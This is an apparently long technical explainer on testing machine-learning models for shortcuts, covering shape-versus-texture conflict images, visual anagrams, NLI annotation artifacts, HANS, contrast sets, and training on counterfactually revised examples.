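texture preference = texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

Ranking the correct class first earns 1 point, second earns 1/2 and hundredth earns 1/100. Ordinary accuracy would give no credit for second or hundredth place. People found the new cues much clearer, with agreement of 0.80 on texture and 0.98 on shape.

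ResNet-50's texture score was 0.77 on the old hybrids and 0.49 on the new images. No image in the new test forces a choice between shape and texture, so the second score does not measure which one the network prefers when they conflict, and it does not reverse the original finding. A network could recognize isolated shapes and isolated textures equally well and still follow texture in every conflict. The adversarially trained network was more sensitive to texture than to shape (0.50 against 0.43) but mostly followed shape on the hybrids, so sensitivity can be a poor guide to what a network does when the two conflict.

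An even split on REFINED-BIAS also depends on the categories, since the shape score might come from easier objects than the texture score. The result does not hold for every older network. Texture preference, calculated from the published sensitivities, is 0.61 for AlexNet and 0.55 for VGG-16.

Kim and colleagues validated the REFINED-BIAS benchmark by checking whether its results matched their expectations about five kinds of training. They expected four kinds to increase shape preference and the fifth, adversarial training, to have no particular effect. The benchmark's results matched all five expectations, while results from the old hybrids matched only one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a benchmark should help researchers find out how adversarial training affects the use of cues. The expected pattern also disappeared when they used categories with less distinctive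 shapes and textures.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues measure sensitivity to overall shape differently, by keeping the texture identical across images. Each of their visual anagrams is a set of 16 square tiles that can be arranged to form either of two animals, such as a wolf or an elephant. They made the anagrams with a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, they combined the model's prediction for the wolf with its prediction for the elephant on the rearranged tiles, so that the final tiles fit both pictures.

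The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network gets credit only if it correctly names both animals in a pair. A network that used the contents of the tiles and ignored their arrangement would give the same answer twice and score zero. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, scored 23.6% after ordinary training on labels. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with captions, scored 77.8%. The two transformers had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), so the difference did not show up in ordinary accuracy. The best networks came close to human performance.

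Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on anagram scores. This suggests they mainly make networks less responsive to texture, without making them much better at using the arrangement of an object's parts. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in anagram scores.

Details at the seams where tiles meet are apparently not enough to solve the anagrams, since BagNets, which can use only small patches, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Doshi and colleagues also altered DINOv2, one of the high-scoring transformers, so that at selected layers each patch could receive information only from its near neighbors. Its score fell sharply when they did this in the middle layers, but barely changed when they blocked only the connections between near neighbors.

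The anagrams are computer-generated paintings in a single style, so some networks may do badly because the pictures are unfamiliar. The scoring is also strict, since a network that named 41% of the individual animals correctly would score only about 17% if its successes were spread independently across the pairs. ResNet-50's low score therefore doesn't mean it ignores arrangement completely.

### What survives of the original claim

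The original observation still holds. On the 2018 hybrids, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training choose the texture's category far more often than the shape's, and Kim and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and got nearly the same figure. The critics have weakened the inference from this preference to what the networks rely on in ordinary photographs, and have shown that the size of the preference depends on details such as the background. But the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper overstates the opposite case, since a network can rely on local shape in photographs and still prefer texture when shape and texture conflict.

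The new tests also support part of the original contrast between networks and people. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle and did poorly on the anagrams. Both results suggest that the network makes limited use of the overall arrangement of an object's parts, which people can use well when they need to.

Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel, two of the original authors, also co-wrote *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). The paper restates the texture finding and does not discuss Burgert and colleagues' critique, but it acknowledges that shape bias ignores accuracy.

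Wolff and colleagues also found that blurring the test images raised the shape bias of a large OpenCLIP model from 60% to 96%, the same as the human score, without retraining. Its accuracy across a wider set of altered images fell from 78% to 72%. The blur roughly matches the fine detail that human vision loses when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. Some of the gap between networks and people may therefore come from the detail available to each rather than from how they weigh shape against texture. A network's shape-bias score thus depends on the kind of image used in the test as well as on the network.

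Some researchers now use conflict and suppression tests together. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network on photographs while also having it imitate another network that had learned from an event camera. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they capture edges more reliably than textures. The trained network chose shape on the hybrids more often than an ordinary network did, and its accuracy fell more steeply as the researchers shuffled smaller and smaller tiles. They cite the distinction between preference and reliance, and describe the hybrid result only as a shift of preference towards shape. The shuffling result is separate evidence that the network also relied more on shape, though the same doubts about what shuffling does to an image apply.

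## Challenge sets that target a suspected shortcut in language models

A challenge set is a test set that researchers build to target one named phenomenon or one suspected shortcut. In text, they usually do this by writing conflict inputs.

Much of this work uses natural language inference, the task in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The model classifies one sentence (the premise) as entailing another (the hypothesis), contradicting it or doing neither (neutral).

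### How annotators give the label away

Two of the standard collections are SNLI, which takes its premises from photo captions, and MultiNLI, which covers many genres. Researchers built both by showing premises to online workers and asking them to write three hypotheses per premise, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' habits left clues to the label, or "annotation artifacts".

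One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is vaguer ("at least three people"), the neutral one adds a purpose ("to help provide for her family") and the contradiction adds "not". Across the data, words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an entailment described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and both "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in SNLI.

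Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, a partial-input baseline like Feng and colleagues'. The classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on each. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried the same thing on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) and clearly beat the most-common-label score on six. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in model-written hypotheses, and a classifier trained on one model's data also did well on data from others.

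A partial-input baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a model that sees both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues thought that such models did use it. One model scored 87.6% on the MultiNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 64.1% on the rest, but the first group may be easier for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. They found that models that saw both sentences did use the premise, even when a strong clue in the hypothesis pointed to another label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on the partial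 input, depending on the task and the data.

### HANS

Gururangan and colleagues also noticed that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS to test for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, which they call heuristics:

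- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure.

All three heuristics are usually right in MultiNLI. Among its roughly 393,000 training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it gives the right answer in 89% of the cases where it applies. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation only in the premise, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic.

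McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template has the form "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]", with "The [noun 2] [verb]" as its hypothesis. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, which made 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of any of the verbs, because otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" just for being absurd.

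The main model they tested was BERT, which Google had trained on a large amount of text. They trained it further on MultiNLI, a step called fine-tuning, and it reached 84% accuracy on the ordinary test set. The table shows its accuracy on HANS, where "contradiction" and "neutral" both count as "non-entailment" and chance is 50%.

| Heuristic | Pair for which it is right | Pair for which it is wrong | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong |
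|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

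Three older types of model did even worse overall on the pairs where the heuristics fail. Online workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, while linguists averaged 97%. But the workers scored about the same whether the answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so the heuristics don't explain their mistakes.

As with other conflict tests, BERT's failure is weaker evidence about which rule it had learned. In every HANS pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, so the test has no low-overlap pairs for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, artificial sentence would get similar scores. The three heuristics are also nested, so a model that followed only the broadest one would fail all three parts of the test.

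### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All the runs used the same pretrained BERT and the same training examples, and differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

On ordinary MultiNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. On the HANS pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, they scored between 5% and 55%. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT had scored 0% on these swaps in the original HANS experiment, but a different seed could have led to quite a different conclusion.

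Every copy was still right on at least 93% of the pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic. The better copies had therefore learned to distinguish the two kinds of pair to some extent, rather than just answering "non-entailment" more often.

So knowing a model's architecture, training data, pretrained weights and ordinary test score may not be enough to infer which rule it learned. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences determine which of them training reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that fits this explanation. The copies that did well on lexical overlap and those that did badly lie in separate "basins", regions of low error with higher error between them.

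The training setup still predicts some results. No copy scored above 14% on the pairs that contradict the subsequence heuristic, or above 4% when the premise was passive and the hypothesis reversed who did what. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments with color and shape, ten random starts also produced much the same ranking of cues. Researchers have to train several copies to find out how much the seed matters, and a developer who wants to know what one particular model learned has to test that model. The problem persists in *UNMASK* (2026), which reports BERT's accuracy as 84.6% ± 0.2 points on MultiNLI and 9.5% ± 9.8 points on the lexical overlap conflicts.

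### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model might fail a challenge set because its training data contained too few examples of the right kind, or because it cannot learn the phenomenon. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. They take a model that has failed, fine-tune it on a small number of examples from the challenge set, and then test it on new examples from both the challenge set and the original data. They distinguish three outcomes:

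- If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably had a gap.
- If neither score changes, the model probably has a weakness that a little more data can't fix.
- If its score on the original data falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains artifacts that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples from several challenge sets that other researchers had made from MultiNLI. One set added "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which reduces word overlap without changing the label. Another added "and false is not true", which introduces a negation. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples from either set, a model called ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost, and it still did well on ordinary examples. Fine-tuning hardly helped on a set with misspelled words.

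ESIM also needed only 100 examples to close the whole gap on a numerical reasoning set, though its accuracy on MultiNLI dropped substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, and Liu and colleagues found a better explanation, which is that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on that set. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral.

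A successful inoculation is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have learned either the phenomenon or a shortcut in the challenge set. It may have learned a shortcut even if the original score holds up. For example, it could learn to ignore "and true is true" without understanding anything more about overlap. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz et al., 2019) points out that a model can improve on one challenge set and still fail another that targets the same phenomenon, such as one with more complex sentences. An unsuccessful inoculation is also ambiguous, because more examples or a different training procedure might have worked.

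A larger experiment in the original HANS study found both real learning and a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data, it scored 100% on every part of HANS and lost no accuracy on MultiNLI. They then retrained it without some of the templates and tested it on the omitted ones. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100% even though it had not trained on any, so it had learned something more general than the templates. But its accuracy on passive sentences that entail their hypothesis fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passive sentences with the opposite label, and BERT had apparently learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

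### Current language models and contamination

A current language model's score on HANS would be harder to interpret than BERT's, because the sentences and the code that generates them have been public since 2019 and may be in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. A low score would still be informative, but a model trained on enough of HANS could learn its 30 templates, as BERT did, and score well without being any better at inference in general.

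*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested a range of large language models, all now at least two years old, for six shortcuts, including the three from HANS, and found that the models often relied on them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to choose among five diagnoses for a written medical case. Some training cases included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. The model was 65.8% accurate on test cases without a suggestion, but only 37.0% accurate when the researchers added a wrong suggestion to the same cases. Fine-tuning can therefore still produce a shortcut in a model much larger than BERT, even when the shortcut is wrong in 30% of the training cases that contain it.

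Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied eight newer language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, without fine-tuning them. They removed all the nouns from MultiNLI examples, which makes many of them difficult or impossible for people, and measured

share retained = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance).

The seven models that answered directly retained 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, the seven models retained only 14% to 29%. The models might have memorized MultiNLI, or the remaining words might give away the label.

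The evidence favors the second explanation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public training data for the OLMo models and found the premises of 21% of MultiNLI examples and more than 70% of those in the first two parts of ANLI. The models therefore did worse on the dataset whose text they had probably seen more of. For both datasets, hypotheses long enough to check rarely appeared in the training data. *Lost in Inference* (2024) also found that contamination had almost no effect on inference scores in two models trained from scratch for the study.

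To rule out memorization more directly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new examples from text that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models retained more of their performance on the imitations than on the other examples. When they removed function words such as "not" instead, the advantage reversed, as one would expect if those words had been giving away the answer.

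These results show that models can use the clues to answer many examples correctly when the nouns are missing. The models may use them less when the whole sentence is available, as Srikanth and Rudinger found for an earlier model. Removing words can also make a model favor one label, which distorts its score. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI examples. It retained only 22% by raw accuracy, but 49% after correcting for this preference. Favoring one label can also distort scores on HANS, because "non-entailment" is the right answer to all of its conflict pairs.

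Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, retained about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%). Reasoning may make a model less dependent on such clues, but this result comes from one model and 400 examples per task, and its scores could not be corrected for a preference for one label.

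## Contrast sets: small edits that change the correct label

To build a contrast set, researchers edit items from an existing test set just enough to change the correct answer. A rule that depends only on the unedited parts of an item gives the same answer before and after the edit, so it must get at least one of the two wrong, even if nobody has thought of that rule. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, had to guess which shortcut a model might use before they could write HANS.

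### Pivots, distance and consistency

Gardner and colleagues call the original test item *x* the pivot. A decision boundary is usually a line or surface that separates classes, but sentences don't lie in a space with obvious surfaces. They therefore define the boundary as the set of all possible inputs with their correct labels. The local decision boundary around the pivot is the part of that set close to it:

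{(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*}

Here *y′* is the correct label for *x′*, *d* measures the distance between two inputs, and *ε* sets how close they must be. A contrast set is any sample from the local decision boundary, usually one where most items have a different label from the pivot. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every item correctly, including the pivot.

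Gardner and colleagues let experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, judge whether an edit is small, instead of giving a formula for *d*. The experts list the phenomena that the dataset should test, draw pivots from the test set and edit them with that list in mind.

One pivot comes from IMDb, a collection of film reviews that a model must label positive or negative. The reviewer had high hopes despite a bad review in the newspaper, was "extremely tolerant", sat through the whole film and felt "quite sick by the end". In the edited version, the reviewer was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy", which changes the correct label from negative to positive. Both versions mention the bad newspaper review, so a model that labels a review negative whenever it contains those words will get the edited version wrong. But a model that counts cheerful and gloomy words might get both right,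 because the edit changes those words too.

In NLVR2, a model must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One sentence describes two chow dogs, similar in color and pose, face to face in one image. It is true of the original photographs but becomes false if "two" changes to "three", "chow dogs" to "cats", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". The researchers also kept the original sentence and changed what the photographs show to make it false. A model that always answered "false" would be right on four of these five items, but the set would not count towards its consistency.

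### Why no model takes part in the editing

An adversarial example is almost the reverse of a contrast set. It is an input edited so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer doesn't, for instance by replacing a word in a review with a synonym. This shows that the model responds to something it should ignore, whereas a contrast set tests whether it misses changes that matter. Doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. A model that called every review negative would be immune to adversarial examples, but would fail every pair in which the edit flips the label.

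Gardner and colleagues want contrast sets to describe the task, whereas adversarial examples are usually aimed at a particular model. They therefore advise writers not to look at any model's answers while editing. If writers kept only the edits that fooled BERT, the set would mostly measure BERT's weaknesses, and another model might score higher because it had different ones. Gardner and colleagues do allow writers to try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena are worth the effort. They also recommend publishing contrast sets together with new datasets, since knowledge of existing models can bias sets written later. Their own sets are open to this bias because they wrote them for datasets already in use.

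### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. For each dataset, they tested a model that was at or near the best available around 2020. The table shows five of the ten datasets. The scores for DROP and Quoref give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Dataset | Task | Average items per set | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
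|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Label film reviews | 2.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 3.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | 2.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out who or what a passage refers to | 2.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| English parsing | Decide what a phrase modifies | 2.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

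The parsing result shows most clearly what went wrong. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency". The parser, which scores 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark, was right on 97 of the 150 original sentences and 69 of the 150 edited ones. It got both sentences right in only 26 pairs, and exactly one right in 114 pairs, or 76%. Since each sentence has only two reasonable readings, the parser probably gave both sentences the same reading in most of those 114 pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it has a fixed bias about which of the two words "with" attaches to, and hardly uses the rest of the phrase.

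The model might also score lower on the edited items because they are harder. To check this, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each for four of the datasets. None of them answered items they had written. On IMDb, people scored 94.3 on the originals and 93.9 on the edited versions, so difficulty does not explain the model's loss of 9.6 points. On Quoref, people's scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, nearly half as much as the model's. Some Quoref edits add a step, for example by asking for the name of someone's father instead of the person's name, so part of the model's drop probably comes from harder questions.

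DROP, where the model's score fell furthest, has no human comparison, and some of its edits add reasoning steps. But in a sample of 100 edits, the model scored highest on those that added a step (67.5) and lowest on those that reordered events (47.3), so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

Suppose there are two possible labels and each set is a pair, one original and one edit with the opposite label. Three very different rules then have the same accuracy:

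| Rule | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the edit and give the same answer twice | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin for each item | 50% | 25% |
| Change the answer after every edit, but get both answers backwards in half the pairs | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy equals consistency plus half the share of pairs with exactly one right answer. An accuracy of 75% is therefore compatible with any consistency from 50% to 75%. A model with 50% consistency misses the edit in half the pairs, giving the same answer twice, while one with 75% consistency changes its answer after every edit but gets both answers wrong in a quarter of the pairs. Pooled accuracy cannot distinguish these two models.

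*WorldFact-Bench* (2026) has a case close to the first row of the table. It pairs original images with edited versions and tests whether detectors can tell them apart. The detector CO-SPY was right on 91.23% of the originals but on only 6.38% of the edited images and 1.83% of the pairs. It answered "real" nearly every time, so it would have seemed very good if tested only on the originals.

Pooled accuracy can also stay the same while a model's answers change. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) found that editing logical-reasoning questions barely affected most models' accuracy, but individual answers flipped between versions, particularly on a difficult dataset of law-school admission questions.

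Consistency falls as sets get larger, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. A model that is right on 90% of items, with independent errors, would be consistent on 81% of pairs, 73% of sets of three and 59% of sets of five. Coin-flipping would give 25%, 12.5% and about 3%. Comparing IMDb's 77.8 directly with NLVR2's 30.1 is therefore misleading. For NLVR2, with sets of about three items and the accuracies in the table, independent errors would give a consistency of roughly 27%, so the actual figure adds little to the accuracies. For parsing, independent errors would give about 30%. The actual 17.3% is well below that, which is further evidence that the parser tends to ignore the edit.

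### Cost and coverage

Most of the edits took Gardner and colleagues one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. But three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking 588 film reviews, and each parsing edit took 10 to 15 minutes because few sentences allow a natural edit that changes what a phrase modifies.

The experts' list of phenomena limits what the edits can reveal, so if nobody edits a negation, a model's trouble with negation may stay hidden. Some datasets have no obvious list. BoolQ, for example, consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, which nobody designed to test particular phenomena. Where a list exists, researchers can score each phenomenon separately. On a dataset about the order of events, the model was right on 66.5% of the edits that changed which event the text mentions first, and on 60.0% of those that changed a linking word such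 as "once".

### Generating the edits automatically

Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could make these edits, because a program that can reliably change the correct label can usually already do the task. Two early methods avoided this problem by using structured information. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) made the edits with a detailed computer grammar of English, though people still chose the phenomena. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) used questions about images whose objects and relations were already recorded, so a program could change a question and look up the new answer. But its six question templates produced edits for only 9.8% of about 132,000 questions.

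Language models can edit almost any text, but someone has to check that the correct label changed. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 3,000 edited items from SNLI, and people reviewed only 10% of them. *iFlip* (2026) reports that automatic edits often change only some mentions of an entity or produce unnatural text. The *iFlip* edits are designed to change a model's prediction, so they would suit a contrast set only if someone checked the correct labels separately.

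Language models can also do some of the checking. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language models as judges of 529 edits that people had made to restaurant reviews, in a sample that deliberately included many failed edits. Keeping only the edits that both judges approved removed 84% of the failures and raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%, but it also removed half of the correct edits. About 6% of the remaining pairs would still have wrong labels, so a perfect model would appear to fail them.

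Image generators have similar problems. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) rejected 511 of 2,287 edited images, mostly made by changing one detail of a scene, such as the color of a tin. Of about 13,800 edited images in *MinCU* (2026), just over 10,000 passed verification, and the best 2,000 form the benchmark.

### Recent language and vision-language models

Famous puzzles are good examples to edit when testing language models, because the models have probably seen the original solutions during training. Malek, Ge and colleagues edited 97 of them to make the answers obvious (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all become the same color. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons,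 so they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the easier versions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%. The researchers also had language models reword 64 of the easier versions in new settings, with the same logic. The rewording raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these problems from 55% to 66% and o3's from 75% to 80%, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle was part of the difficulty. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same pattern with 149 edits of 25 puzzles. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

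Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, which are vision-language models such as CLIP that rate how similar an image and a caption are. Each item has two images and two captions, and a model passes only if it rates both correct matches above both wrong ones. Random ratings would pass 1/6 of the time (16.7%), because four of the 24 possible orders of the four ratings put both correct matches on top. All 22 encoders scored below this level, and the best scored 13.9%.

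When the edit swapped the colors of two objects, 21 of the encoders scored 5.8% or less. Delisle and Perona infer that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong match. But an encoder that rated the same caption higher for both images would also fail every time, without preferring wrong matches, just as a rule that ignores the edit has a consistency of 0%. Scores also depend on the scoring method. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) rescored CLIP on Winoground, an older test in the same format, using a method that corrects for content the paired items share, and CLIP's score rose from 9% to 31%.

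A newer test distinguishes models that ignore a difference from models that misinterpret it. *TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 350 pairs of videos in which earlier events differ but the final stretch, the question and the answer options are identical. A model that relies only on the final stretch therefore gives both videos the same answer, as a rule that ignores the edit would.

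| | Accuracy | Different answers to the two videos | Both right, when the answers differ | Both right, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, shown only the last few frames | 42.0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, watching a live stream | 71.3% | 57.1% | 86.0% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, given the whole video | 95.1% | 93.7% | 97.6% | 91.4% |
| People, allowed to replay the video | 93.4% | 91.1% | 96.9% | 88.3% |

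The live-stream model, the best of its kind in the test, failed mostly by giving the same answer for both videos in a pair. Gemini 4 Argon did slightly better than the people tested, but there were only two. In a separate check on half the pairs, Yang and colleagues masked the part of the picture that showed the deciding evidence. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, a related model that does not process live streams, then got 12.0% of pairs entirely right, down from 82.9%. When they masked an equal area elsewhere, it still got 81.7% entirely right, so it was relying on the intended evidence.

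Scores for models that answer partly at random need one more correction. If a model can't distinguish two items and answers "A" with probability *q* each time, it gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which can be as high as 25%. It reverses both answers equally often, so Yang and colleagues subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. DeepSeek-Flash, answering without video, got 2.1% of pairs right and reversed 2.4%, so its correct pairs are no evidence that it could tell the videos apart.

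## Training on counterfactually revised examples

If a small edit to a test item can expose a shortcut, training on similarly edited examples might stop a model from learning it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this for film reviews and natural language inference in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to write counterfactually revised examples, which are texts edited just enough to make a different label correct.

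### How the workers revised the texts

The reviews came from IMDb, excluding the longest fifth. Workers saw a review with its label and had to edit the text so that the opposite label became correct, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a film's "worst ever" scene to its "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others kept a compliment but put it in sarcastic quotation marks. Two workers revised each review, and the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter, so there are usually many ways to reverse a review. The researchers randomly chose one revision of each review, which gave them 1,707 original and 1,707 revised reviews for training.

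For inference, they started with pairs from SNLI. Workers revised the premise alone and the hypothesis alone, once for each of the two other labels. Each pair gained four revisions, so about 1,700 pairs became 8,300. In one pair, the premise says some students are inside a lecture hall and the hypothesis says they are indoors. A worker changed the hypothesis to say they are on a soccer field, which changed the label from entailment to contradiction. Three other workers then checked each label. Each revision took four or five minutes and cost $0.65.

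### Training on one version and testing on the other

The table shows accuracy on film reviews for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier that here adds up a weight for each word. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
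| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM did badly on whichever kind of review it had not trained on. It did respond to some of the edits, because otherwise it would have given both versions of a review the same answer and scored only 20% on the revised ones. BERT lost much less accuracy, perhaps because its pretraining included many texts in which the shortcuts fail. Training on the combined data made both models much more accurate on revised reviews, but one or two points less accurate on original reviews than training on the same number of original reviews alone.

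BERT had more trouble with inference:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 6,600 revised | 64.7% | 64.6% | 67.8% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Trained on 500,000 original pairs, BERT correctly labeled 90.4% of the original test pairs but only 54.3% of those with revised premises. When trained on the combined set, which had a sixtieth as many pairs, it scored ten percentage points higher on revised premises. So, at least on this test, more original data was a poor substitute for revised examples.

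Kaushik and colleagues also trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. It scored 69.0% on original pairs after training on 500,000 of them, and 44.0% after retraining on the combined data. Part of that drop comes from the smaller training set, since training on 8,300 original hypotheses gave 60.2%. The revisions account for the remaining 16 points. Three of the five versions of each pair share the same hypothesis but have three different labels, so that hypothesis alone no longer predicts the label.

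The same classifier is worse than chance on revised premises. Each original hypothesis appears there twice, with the two labels it did not originally have. Because the classifier sees only the hypothesis, it gives the same answer both times as it gave on the original. If that answer was right on the original, it is wrong on both revisions, and if it was wrong on the original, it is right on one of them. The classifier's accuracy on the originals was 69%, so its expected accuracy on the revised premises is (100 − 69) / 2, or 15.5%. Its actual accuracy was 15.4%.

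These scores don't show that the combined data made BERT better at inference in general, because the revised test items came from the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, as the revised training items. When trained to tell original reviews from revised ones, BERT reached 77.3% accuracy, so the revisions have a recognizable style. Data from other sources is a better test of general improvement.

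### Why revision should work

The SVM treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. A worker who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to delete "horror", so the word appears in both the negative original and the positive revision and stops predicting either label. The same applies to every other word the worker leaves alone, including words that nobody suspected of being shortcuts.

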